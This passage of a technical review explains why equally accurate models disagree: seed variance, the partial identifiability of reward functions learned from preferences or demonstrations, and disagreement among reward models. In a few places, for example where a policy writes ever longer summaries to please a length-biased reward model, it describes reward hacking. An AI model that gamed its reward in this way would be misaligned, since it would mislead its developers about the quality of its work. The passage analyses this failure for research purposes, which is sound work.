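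To separate luck from real differences, Jordan calculates how much variation independent errors would produce. Let $n$ be the number of test cases and $\varepsilon_i$ the share of runs that get case $i$ wrong. If a mistake on one case made mistakes on other cases neither more nor less likely, the variance of the test error would equal the sum on the right of this formula. Any excess is evidence that the runs really differ:

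$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\text{Var}(\text{test error}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right)$$

Here $\hat{\sigma}^2$ is the estimated variance of the true error rate. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the test score had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but the true error rate had one of only about 0.03. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring seed is therefore mostly selecting for chance performance on that test set. The main exception on familiar cases came from unstable training. When Jordan fine-tuned the large version of BERT on a small dataset, the true error rate had a standard deviation of about 2 points.

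This is the strongest objection to the seed experiments, but Jordan's own results show that it does not extend to novel cases. Jordan trained 1,000 copies of a network on ImageNet and estimated that the true standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.03 percentage points on ordinary photographs, 0.18 on ObjectNet and 0.26 on sketches. D'Amour and colleagues also found that their models' scores varied more than randomly distributed errors would explain on ObjectNet, but not on ordinary photographs. These differences are real, though a quarter of a point of accuracy would matter little in most uses.

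The differences among the BERT models are far too large to be noise. If the category of swapped subjects and objects had contained only 100 sentence pairs, independent errors at the mean accuracy of 19% would give a standard deviation of at most about 4 points. McCoy and colleagues observed a standard deviation of 17 points. More pairs would make the noise even smaller.

Jordan's argument also concerns average accuracy, whereas a unanimity rule depends on individual answers. The fully trained CIFAR-10 networks hardly differed in quality, but any two of them classified about 5% of the images differently.

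### Which source of randomness matters

A seed can control several things, including the starting weights, the order of the data and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Jordan varied the starting weights, the data order and the random alterations to training images separately. In long training runs, any one of them produced about as much variation as all three together. Two networks that differed at the start only because a single weight had been multiplied by 1.001 disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. Training amplifies small differences, so controlling only one source of randomness would not make the result much less arbitrary.

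*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) found that the source of randomness matters for some networks. The researchers trained groups of 100 networks, varying the starting weights, the data order, dropout or all three. On three datasets of numerical features, changing the starting weights caused the most conflict, and changing all three at once caused about as much. On two image datasets, the sources differed less in their effects, which fits Jordan's result. The researchers used one type of network for the numerical data and another for the images, so they cannot tell whether the data or the network explains the contrast.

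Their results also show that a larger Rashomon set need not contain more conflict. On the numerical data, changing the starting weights spread out the networks' accuracies, so fewer networks came within the tolerance of the best one. Those few still disagreed on more cases than the larger sets produced by varying data order or dropout. Adding models to a set cannot lower its ambiguity, but these sets came from separate groups of networks. A large group of near-copies can conflict less than a small group of very different models, so a designer who wants to know how much the data leave undetermined should look for varied models as well as many of them.

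Sampling noise may explain some of the differences in set size. The test set of handwritten digits has about 1,100 cases, so independent errors could give accuracy a standard deviation of up to 0.6 points, about as much as Apicella and colleagues observed when they changed the starting weights. For recordings of spoken letters, the limit is about 0.9 points, but they observed 1.6 to 1.8. The models often disagreed substantially. On CIFAR-10, where the networks were about 86% accurate, ambiguity reached roughly 50%, so a rule that required unanimity would have abstained on about half of these familiar images.

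### Conflicting diagnoses from equally valid models

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 medical image classifiers in groups of 50. Within each group, the models differed only in the starting weights of their last layer. Among the 1,000 models in the main experiment, a statistical test found only two significantly worse than the best in their group. Yet the choice of model could change the diagnosis for 1.2% of cases in one group of blood-cell classifiers and for 50% in one group of breast-ultrasound classifiers.

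Some of the models described as "equally valid" may actually have been worse than others. The accuracy of the breast-ultrasound models differed by up to 16 percentage points within a group, yet the test could not distinguish them, probably because there were too few cases.

Lockfisch and colleagues found less conflict where a larger network improved accuracy. When they replaced one network with a version almost four times its size, accuracy on one type of eye scan rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of cases on which all 50 models agreed rose by about 10 percentage points. On X-rays, neither figure changed much, but about 5% of cases still switched between agreement and disagreement. A bigger network could thus leave the total conflict nearly unchanged while moving it to different patients.

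Jordan proves a simplified form of a theorem that helps explain the link with accuracy. Suppose a group of networks is calibrated, meaning that answers given by 70% of the networks are right 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Then the average rate at which two networks from the group disagree equals the average error rate of a single network. Real groups can depart from this. The BERT copies had an error rate of about 16% but disagreed on only 7% of ordinary pairs, perhaps because they shared their pretrained weights.

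### How much evidence there is for language models

There is much less evidence about large language models because repeated training becomes expensive as models grow. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare even for fine-tuning, which costs far less than pretraining.

The most systematic work on pretraining uses small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training generally followed the same course, with a few outliers. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that two of the largest models made predictions very unlike the others'. But these two had sudden jumps in loss and performed abnormally, so they are poor evidence of underspecification,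 which requires models to have equal ordinary performance.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much models with different seeds differ in the probabilities they give to the next token. Larger models' predictions grew more alike again late in training, but smaller models' predictions never did. The models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, as expected if they converge where they have plenty of data. Size does not guarantee stable results, though. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), eight versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model differed greatly on several benchmarks, and substantial differences remained when only the starting weights changed.

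Researchers have repeated fine-tuning on somewhat larger models. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports three runs each for models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In one of its control conditions, the standard deviation was below one percentage point on all three benchmarks. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found more variation, roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote. Independent errors alone could not produce that much variation, so some of those runs probably differed in quality. Both results come from benchmark averages, which can hide disagreement on individual questions.

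The clearest evidence about novel cases comes from a deliberately ambiguous grammar task. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small language models that learned to turn statements into questions. The training sentences fitted both the correct rule, which depends on sentence structure, and a simpler rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. For "The dog that can bark is asleep", the correct rule moves "is", while the simpler rule moves "can". The models were tested on sentences where the two rules give different answers, so a model scores 100% if it always follows the correct rule and 0% if it always follows the simpler one. With one mixture of training data, three-layer models clustered around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The extra layers improved the typical score and also made a model's score depend more on its seed.

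No public study appears to have applied the whole protocol to a language model as large as those leading companies now deploy. That would require retraining the model with several seeds, confirming that the resulting models perform equally well on ordinary tests, and then running stress tests. Reward models are easier to study this way because researchers can fine-tune many of them from an existing language model.

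## What preferences and behaviour cannot reveal about a reward function

More data would settle some disagreements between value models, but others would remain even if the developer could observe unlimited human choices, because different reward functions can predict exactly the same choices. A reward function is called partially identifiable when unlimited data of a given kind narrow it down only to a set of alternatives. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call this set the feasible set. It is the same as the admissible set when human feedback is the only evidence and the developer can collect unlimited amounts of it. Lazzati and Metelli point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of the feasible set and treat it as the true reward function.

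### Rewards over time

Much of the theory is about agents that act in steps. At each step the environment is in a state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$. The probabilities of the possible next states are the environment's dynamics. A reward function gives each such transition a number $R(s,a,s')$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so a whole sequence of transitions, or trajectory, has the total value

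$$G = R(s_0,a_0,s_1) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1,s_2) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2,s_3) + \dots$$

This total is the trajectory's return. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. A chatbot that answers a single prompt is the one-step case, where the prompt is the state and the response is the action.

### When ambiguity is harmless

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, represent a source of data as a function $f$. It takes a reward function and returns what the developer would observe if people had that reward function, such as their choices or their behaviour. All reward functions with the same $f(R)$ belong to one group, and no amount of that data can separate them. The intended use is another function $g$, which might turn a reward function into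 an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

In other words, the developer can pick any member of the group and get the same result.

Preferences cannot determine the absolute level of a chatbot reward model's scores, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between them. A model that scores two answers to a prompt 2 and 1 makes the same prediction as one that scores them 102 and 101. The added constant, here 100, can be different for every prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that such constants also do not change the optimal policy in RLHF, even with the usual penalty for moving too far from the original language model. A class of reward functions can therefore reproduce the true preferences without containing the true reward function, as *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating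 Information* (2026) notes.

The same constants are harmful if a system compares scores across prompts, for example to decide which of two users to help first. They would also invalidate a rule that acts whenever every model's score is above zero. A unanimity rule avoids this problem by comparing each action's score with that of the status quo in the same situation, because the constant cancels out.

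### Different rewards, same observations

Potential shaping changes the rewards along the way without changing which policy is best. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, with zero for states where the task is over, and let

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose a delivery robot gets 0 for reaching a customer's door from the depot and 10 for handing over the parcel, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Its return is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. If $\Phi$ is 5 at the door and 0 elsewhere, the rewards for the two steps become 4.5 and 5, and the return is still $4.5 + 0.9 \times 5 = 9$. A robot that reaches the door and waits there forever gets a return of zero under both reward functions, because under the second it loses 0.5 for every step of waiting, and these discounted losses cancel the 4.5 it got for arriving. Both functions therefore lead to the same behaviour, but someone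 reading the second to learn what the customer values would conclude that arriving matters almost as much as delivering.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If people always chose the trajectory with the higher return, a developer could not infer this scale from their choices. The developer can infer it if choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, where doubling a one-point difference in return raises the predicted probability of choosing the better trajectory from 73% to 88%. But this requires knowing how noisy the annotators are, because doubling the rewards changes the predictions exactly as doubling the annotators' sensitivity to rewards would.

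Adding a constant to the reward at every step can reverse the goal. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. If 2 is added to each step's reward, the agent gains one point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. Comparisons between segments (stretches of behaviour) of equal length cannot distinguish these two reward functions, because the constant adds the same amount to both sides. The ambiguity is harmless only if every trajectory from a given state has the same length. In later experiments, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* added 50 artificial comparisons to each dataset to determine the constant, and the learned rewards then led to near-optimal behaviour more often.

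Knox and colleagues also show that a ranking of outcomes may not be enough to determine the best choice. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with even odds of winning or losing, where a loss is worth −10. If a win is worth 11, the gamble has an average value of 0.5 and is the better choice. If a win is worth 9, the average is −0.5 and the safe option is better. In both cases, people who compare outcomes without error prefer winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing, so their comparisons do not show whether the agent should gamble.

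Noise in people's choices helps here, because they make mistakes less often when more is at stake. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would pick the safe outcome over the win about once in 8,100 comparisons if the win is worth 9, and about once in 60,000 if it is worth 11. A developer with unlimited data could tell these rates apart, but a real dataset might contain no such mistakes.

The rewards of transitions that never occur in training can take any value. If a warehouse robot has no way to open the fire door, nothing it does during training depends on the reward for opening it. The ambiguity becomes a problem if someone later gives the robot an arm that can open the door, because its behaviour may then depend on that reward.

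### What each kind of data leaves open

For each source of data, Skalse and colleagues work out which of these changes would go undetected. The table gives their main results for a fixed environment. A noisy demonstrator takes better actions more often than worse ones, with probabilities given by a known formula.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What remains open | Enough for an optimal policy in the same environment? |
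|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states visited | Yes |
| Noisy demonstrations | Potential shaping; moving value between possible next states; rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same $\Phi$ at every starting state; rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |
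| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions; scale; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero | Not always |

The result for noisy comparisons of fragments is consistent with the example of the constant added to every step, because Skalse and colleagues allow fragments of different lengths, including an empty one. If people prefer a single transition to the empty fragment 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the transition a reward of $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1. The method requires annotators who can judge whether one step is better than no step.

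Optimal demonstrations reveal the least about the reward function of any data source that is always enough to find an optimal policy. Someone who always drives to work by the motorway reveals that it is the best route, but not whether the coast road or the city centre comes second. A noisy demonstrator sometimes takes the other routes, and how often they take each one shows how much worse it is. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that noisy demonstrations determine the ranking of all policies in the training environment, while optimal demonstrations do so only in trivial cases. They expect that two reward functions with the same optimal policies will typically rank the other policies very differently.

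Candidate reward functions learned from optimal demonstrations can agree on the best policy and still disagree about whether a proposal would improve on the status quo. This matters for a unanimity rule, which compares the proposal with the status quo even if neither is the best option available.

The result for optimal demonstrations also assumes that when several actions are optimal, the demonstrator takes each of them at least some of the time. The developer can then treat any action the demonstrator never takes as worse. Without this assumption, a reward function that is zero everywhere is compatible with any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal.

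Skalse and colleagues prove that two data sources together narrow down the reward function more than either does alone if each is affected by some change to the reward function that doesn't affect the other. But most sources from the same environment leave similar ambiguities, so the researchers suggest collecting data in several environments instead.

### When the environment changes

Moving reward between an action's possible next states does not change the behaviour of a person who maximises expected reward, as long as the odds and the expected reward stay the same. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes at even odds. One reward function assigns 1 to both outcomes, while another assigns 11 to the first and −9 to the second. The expected reward is 1 under both functions, so the person would act the same way under either.

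| Probability of the first outcome | Average if the outcomes are worth 1 and 1 | Average if they are worth 11 and −9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 9 |
| 10% | 1 | −7 |

Once the odds change, the two reward functions give the action different expected rewards. If doing nothing is worth zero and the first outcome has a probability of only 10%, the action is worth taking under just one of them.

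Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 generalises this example. If the transition probabilities for a state and action differ between training and deployment, then for any number, some reward function has the same averages as the true one in training and has that number as its average for that state and action in deployment. The proof amounts to solving two equations with at least two unknowns. For example, outcomes worth $1+d$ and $1-d$ average 1 at even odds and $1 + 0.8d$ at odds of 90 to 10, so setting $d$ to −126.25 makes the new average −100. One reward function can do this for every affected state and action at once, so the training data may provide almost no information about how good actions are in the new environment.

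The theorem applies to any data that can be derived from a Q-function, which gives the expected return from taking an action in a state and then following a given policy. Because a Q-function only averages over next states, shifting reward between those states leaves it unchanged as long as the average stays the same. Optimal and noisy demonstrations can both be derived from Q-functions, so neither can guarantee that a reward function learned from them will work under new dynamics.

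Noisy comparisons of fragments avoid this weakness because annotators judge the outcomes themselves. They would choose between the two outcomes at random if both were worth 1, and would almost always choose the first if they were worth 11 and −9. But these comparisons cannot determine the value of an outcome that was impossible in training and becomes possible later.

How much the theorem matters in practice depends on how extreme rewards can be. If the probability of the first outcome rises only from 50% to 51%, the average becomes $1 + 0.02d$, and raising it to 9 requires outcomes worth 401 and −399. A developer who knows that every outcome is worth between −10 and 10 can be sure that the new average lies between 0.82 and 1.18. The ambiguity disappears if rewards depend only on the state and the action, because then no value can be moved between next states. That is a poor assumption for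 something like surgery, where most of the value depends on whether the patient recovers. Potential shaping, by contrast, leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any dynamics, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

### Separating goals from mistakes

All these results assume that the developer knows how people turn their values into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The developer sees only the behaviour $p(R)$.

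Someone who eats cake every day might like cake and act rationally. They might equally want to avoid cake but always choose the worst available action, or have no goals and act from habit. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. Their proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. Without further assumptions, even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Whatever an AI system then does, its loss of value under some possible reward function is at least half the maximum possible loss.

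Preferring simple explanations does not exclude the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. If a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ explain the behaviour, so do the opposite planner and $-R$, and reversing both adds only a few characters to the program. They also show that some absurd explanations are among the simplest, including a perfectly rational planner whose only goal is to do whatever the person does.

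They argue that a realistic explanation is much longer, because it has to record every human bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, supported by examples and by the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. The result about opposite signs is proved, although the proof assumes a programming language in which such reversals are short.

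Under a unanimity rule, the system would never act if the admissible set contained both $R$ and $-R$, because any action that scores higher than the status quo under $R$ scores lower under $-R$. Observing the person in more environments does not necessarily help, because the opposite planner can explain the behaviour there too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that developers need normative assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. People seem to share many of them, since they often agree about one another's motives and errors.

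The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that annotators choose the better response more often than not. This assumption rules out the reversed reward function and is probably true for most everyday comparisons. But where annotators usually make the same mistake, the reward model learns the mistake as a preference.

### Dependence on the assumed model of choice

A less drastic error in the assumed model of choice also changes the inferred reward. Developers usually assume that annotators compare two segments by the sum of the rewards in each. Knox and colleagues propose that annotators compare them by regret, which measures how far the actions fall short of the best ones available. In their example, one segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall, and the other shows a car swerving away from an imminent crash and only scraping the wall. The first has the higher sum of rewards because the car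 has not yet hit the wall, but the second has the lower regret. If an annotator prefers the second, the usual assumption makes that preference evidence that scrapes are not so bad, while the regret assumption makes it evidence that swerving was the right decision.

Knox and colleagues collected choices from online workers in a simulated delivery task. Regret predicted those choices better than sums of rewards did, and the reward functions learned with it led to better behaviour. They also proved that unlimited choices based on regret always identify the optimal policies, even if the discount factor is unknown. Choices based on sums of rewards cannot reveal the discount factor when each segment has only one step, as in the best-known applications to language models. The advantage of regret depends on annotators recognising the best action, which they are less likely to do in tasks they do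 not understand well.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes earlier work according to which training learns an advantage function instead of the reward function if annotators choose by regret but the developer's model assumes they compare sums of rewards. An advantage function measures how much worse each action is than the best one. It may produce good behaviour in the training environment, which could explain why the usual method often works. But the best action depends on the environment's dynamics, so an advantage function learned in one environment may rank actions wrongly in another.

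When the assumed formula is wrong, the result can also depend on which responses the developer shows to annotators. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove this for Bradley-Terry reward models, even with unlimited data. One of their examples has three people who each rank three responses consistently:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
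| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, so the best-fitting scores are a compromise. If the developer samples all three responses equally often, they get equal scores. If C comes up twice as often as each of the others, comparisons with C have the most influence on the fit. B usually beats C and A usually loses to C, so B gets a higher score than A. The fitted model then predicts that people will prefer B to A about 58% of the time, although two-thirds of them prefer A. Two developers who use the same formula and consult the same people could get conflicting reward models because they sampled the responses at different rates.

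*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) studies comparisons with four possible answers instead of two. It first derives all the reward functions that would produce the same answers, then examines what a developer can guarantee despite the remaining ambiguity.

### How real training differs from the theory

Real datasets are finite, so they leave more reward functions in the admissible set than the table suggests. The results for noisy data assume that the developer knows the exact probability of every choice, which would take unlimited data to learn, but annotators see most pairs only a few times, if at all.

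Ambiguity enlarges the admissible set but leaves the true reward function in it. A false assumption about how people choose can exclude the true reward function and leave a small set of wrong candidates that agree with one another. A unanimity rule then loses its guarantee, which requires at least one correct candidate. Skalse and Abate argue that every practical model of human behaviour is wrong to some degree. Most assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, but psychologists have found that both assumptions are often false.

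The theory is too pessimistic in other respects. The theorems allow any reward function, while a developer may have good reason to limit how large rewards can be or what they can depend on. Skalse and colleagues' test for harmlessness is also pass or fail, so a group of reward functions fails it even if choosing the wrong one would matter little. Lazzati and Metelli therefore measure the largest loss that a wrong choice could cause for a particular use. Suppose every candidate reward function ranks one policy above another, but the difference ranges from 2 to 6 points. An estimate of 4 is then wrong by at most 2. That may be too imprecise for setting a price, but a system that only has to choose between the two policies can safely take the higher-ranked one.

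## Reward models trained on the same preferences

If underspecification explains why value models disagree, reward models trained on the same human preferences should disagree on unusual outputs even when they differ only in their seeds. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* by pretraining the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes. The five versions differed only in the seed, which determined their starting weights and which part of a large collection of web text each one read. The researchers then fine-tuned each version five times on the same data with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each size and task.

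Two of the tasks used annotators' preferences, either between two summaries of a Reddit post or between two replies from a chat assistant. In the third task, the models learned to judge whether one text follows from another, so that they could score how faithful a news summary is to its article. The table shows mean accuracy on held-out data, with the standard deviation across the 25 models in brackets, in percentage points.

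| Parameters | Reddit summaries | Assistant replies | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% (0.3) | 66.7% (0.7) | 86.7% (0.9) |
| 770 million | 69.3% (0.7) | 68.5% (0.4) | 88.3% (1.2) |
| 3 billion | 71.4% (0.8) | 69.2% (0.6) | 91.3% (0.5) |

Within each group of 25, the models are almost equally accurate, although none of them is very accurate on the two preference tasks.

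### How often the models pick the same output

For each prompt, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled several outputs from a language model and recorded which one each reward model scored highest. This measures how often two reward models agree on a pair of outputs or, when there are more than two outputs, how often they would make the same best-of-n choice. The figures below are for the largest models.

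| Outputs to choose from | Agreement by chance | Summaries, different pretraining | Summaries, same pretraining | Replies, different pretraining | Replies, same pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 78.1% | 85.9% | 81.2% | 86.0% |
| 4 | 25% | 61.8% | 74.3% | 66.6% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 6% | 40.0% | 56.7% | 43.6% | 54.7% |
| 32 | 3% | 32.3% | 49.7% | 34.5% | 46.6% |

Two reward models from different pretraining runs choose different best-of-16 outputs more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. They also disagree on 22% of ordinary pairs of summaries, so the claim that value models agree on familiar cases holds only roughly for these models. This is expected, since each model ranks more than a quarter of the test pairs wrongly.

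The fall from 78% to 40% looks like evidence that selection leads the models onto unfamiliar ground, but most of it is arithmetic. Sixteen outputs usually include several good ones, and a small difference between two reward models is enough to change which comes first. If the two models' scores follow a joint normal distribution, agreement on 78.1% of pairs implies a correlation of

$$\rho = \sin\big(\pi\,(0.781 - 0.5)\big) \approx 0.77$$

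Two models with that correlation would pick the same output from 16 about 43% of the time. The observed 40% is only slightly lower.

Between the smallest and the largest model size, accuracy on summaries rose by almost six percentage points, but agreement on ordinary pairs fell. It dropped from 81% to 78% between models from different pretraining runs and from 90% to 86% between models from the same run.

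### Why optimisation raises disagreement

A different choice does little harm if the second model considers it nearly as good. So Eisenstein and colleagues also measured how other reward models score the output that one of them has selected. These are the average scores for summaries, again with the largest models:

| Outputs to choose from | Score from the model that selected | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining |
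|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

The Bradley-Terry formula leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt. To compare scores in this way, the researchers added a small penalty in training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

The gap in the table arises even if the models are equally good. Each model's score can be seen as a part that all the models share plus an individual part. The output that one model scores highest tends to be high in both parts. A second model gives that output the same shared part, but its own individual part is only average. The more outputs the first model chooses from, the higher its individual part for the chosen output, so the gap between it and the models with different pretraining grows from 0.27 with four outputs to 0.53 with 64.

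However, the gap stays proportional to the improvement. When two reward models have different pretraining, the improvement over a single random output is about 76% as large by the other model's scores as by the selecting model's, whether there are two outputs to choose from or 64. This is close to the correlation of 0.77 calculated from ordinary pairs. Best-of-n therefore widens the difference in scores without making the models noticeably less alike. It can make an output at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the original language model, because the output must be among the $n$ draws to be selected. For best-of-64, the shift in distribution therefore has $M$ no larger than 64.

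Reinforcement learning can go much further because it changes the language model that writes the outputs. In theory, it leads to a policy that produces output $y$ with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original language model, $r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$. For summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.5. At 0.1, an output that scores one point higher than another becomes about 22,000 times more likely relative to it. Outputs that the original model would almost never have written can become typical, and annotators are unlikely to have compared anything like them.

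Reward models may agree on familiar outputs and still differ in ways that such training exposes. Suppose accurate summaries in the preference data also tend to be slightly longer. One reward model might base its scores mainly on accuracy and another mainly on length, and they would still rank most pairs the same way. Apicella and colleagues call this decision-basis multiplicity. A policy trained against the second model can raise its score by writing ever longer summaries, whether or not they are accurate. The two reward models then disagree, like the candidates in the earlier example of reported satisfaction and actual welfare.

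Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning and compared how different reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, most of all when $\lambda$ was small, and was lower between models with different pretraining. This is better evidence for underspecification than the best-of-n results, because here the relationship between the models' scores does weaken. But part of the fall may occur because training makes a policy's outputs more alike, which would make any two reward models rank them less consistently.

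*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a harder version of the standard benchmark, also shows the contrast between the two methods. When 113 reward models were used to choose among 16 answers, a model's benchmark score predicted the quality of its chosen answers well (a correlation of 0.87). In reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, the benchmark could identify poor ones, but some of the highest-scoring ones gave disappointing results when the reward model and the policy came from different lines of language models or had learned from different prompts. Accuracy on ordinary outputs therefore predicts results under mild optimisation, such as choosing among 16 answers, much better than results under reinforcement learning.

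Disagreement among the reward models does not always grow, because a policy can exploit mistakes that they all share.

### What the base model contributes

Many scoring functions fit the same preferences, so something else must determine which one training produces. One possible factor is the language model the reward model was trained from, since the reward model may keep some of its tendencies.

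*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares ten public reward models by having each score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed greatly, even between models from the same developer. One developer had used the same preference data to train two reward models, one built on Google's Gemma language models and the other on Meta's Llama models. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the Llama-based model gave its highest to variants of "Freedom". The choice between Gemma and Llama accounted for about 27% of the variation in how the ten models' rankings differed.

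Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) quantified this observation in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They tested ten leading reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, on 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They took the answers from psychology word lists about agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "ability"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family").

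When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When it was about the worst thing, both differences reversed. The effect was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. The difference is relative, since both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

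The reversal matters because a model might give high scores to certain words whatever the question. Something like this seems to have happened in a second test with moral vocabulary. Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher than Llama-based models did for both questions, so this difference in ranking is poor evidence of a difference in values. Words about care did show the expected reversal.

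Public reward models also differ in size, training data and method, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They trained one from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and one from a Gemma model with 2 billion, using the same preference data and settings for both. With a dataset of about 77,000 preferences, the two reward models were furthest apart at the start of training. The gap narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same.

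Another experiment used a different dataset and varied the number of preferences from about 13,000 to 106,000. The gap shrank as the data grew, and about 100,000 preferences removed most of it. More data also meant longer training, but longer training alone probably does not explain the result, because the gap in the first experiment stopped narrowing early. For this pair of models, the disagreement came largely from having too few preferences, not from ambiguity that would remain with unlimited data.

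The gap persisted in two other comparisons. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and still differed from the others after training on 106,000 preferences. The gap was also large between public Llama-based and Gemma-based models trained on more than 630,000 preferences. Their developers used a method designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, and it may also preserve the model's leanings.

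The leanings were already present before any preference training. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that the original language models gave to the same words, in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions. They also compared Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion. In all 21 pairings, the Llama model favoured "Freedom" over "Love" relative to the Gemma model, and the difference generally grew with model size.

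The main weakness of this evidence is that one-word answers are unlike the responses that reward models normally score. The preference data rarely contain them, so the method is a stress test. A model that ranks "Freedom" above "Love" might still give the same scores as other models to two paragraphs of advice about a family quarrel. The earlier study did find similar patterns in answers of several tokens, but those answers came from an algorithm that searched for extreme scores. The controlled runs also trained only a small set of added weights (low-rank adaptation), which may have left more of the original model intact than full fine-tuning would.

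Malik and colleagues provide evidence from full responses. They trained reward models on the same preferences with different base models and reported the best result for each combination. Two of them have nearly the same average score on RewardBench 2 but different strengths:

| Category | Qwen-based, 7 billion parameters | Llama-based, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 73.3 | 72.8 |
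| Factual accuracy | 74.7 | 74.3 |
| Precise instructions | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Mathematics | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Safety | 79.8 | 89.6 |
| Staying on topic | 81.4 | 90.7 |
| Several equally good answers | 87.6 | 76.4 |

The two models differ by about ten points in four of the six categories, but a developer who looked only at the average would see no reason to choose one over the other. Safety is one of those four, so the choice affects how well the reward model distinguishes proper refusals from harmful answers. The mathematics result probably reflects an ability that Qwen models already had.

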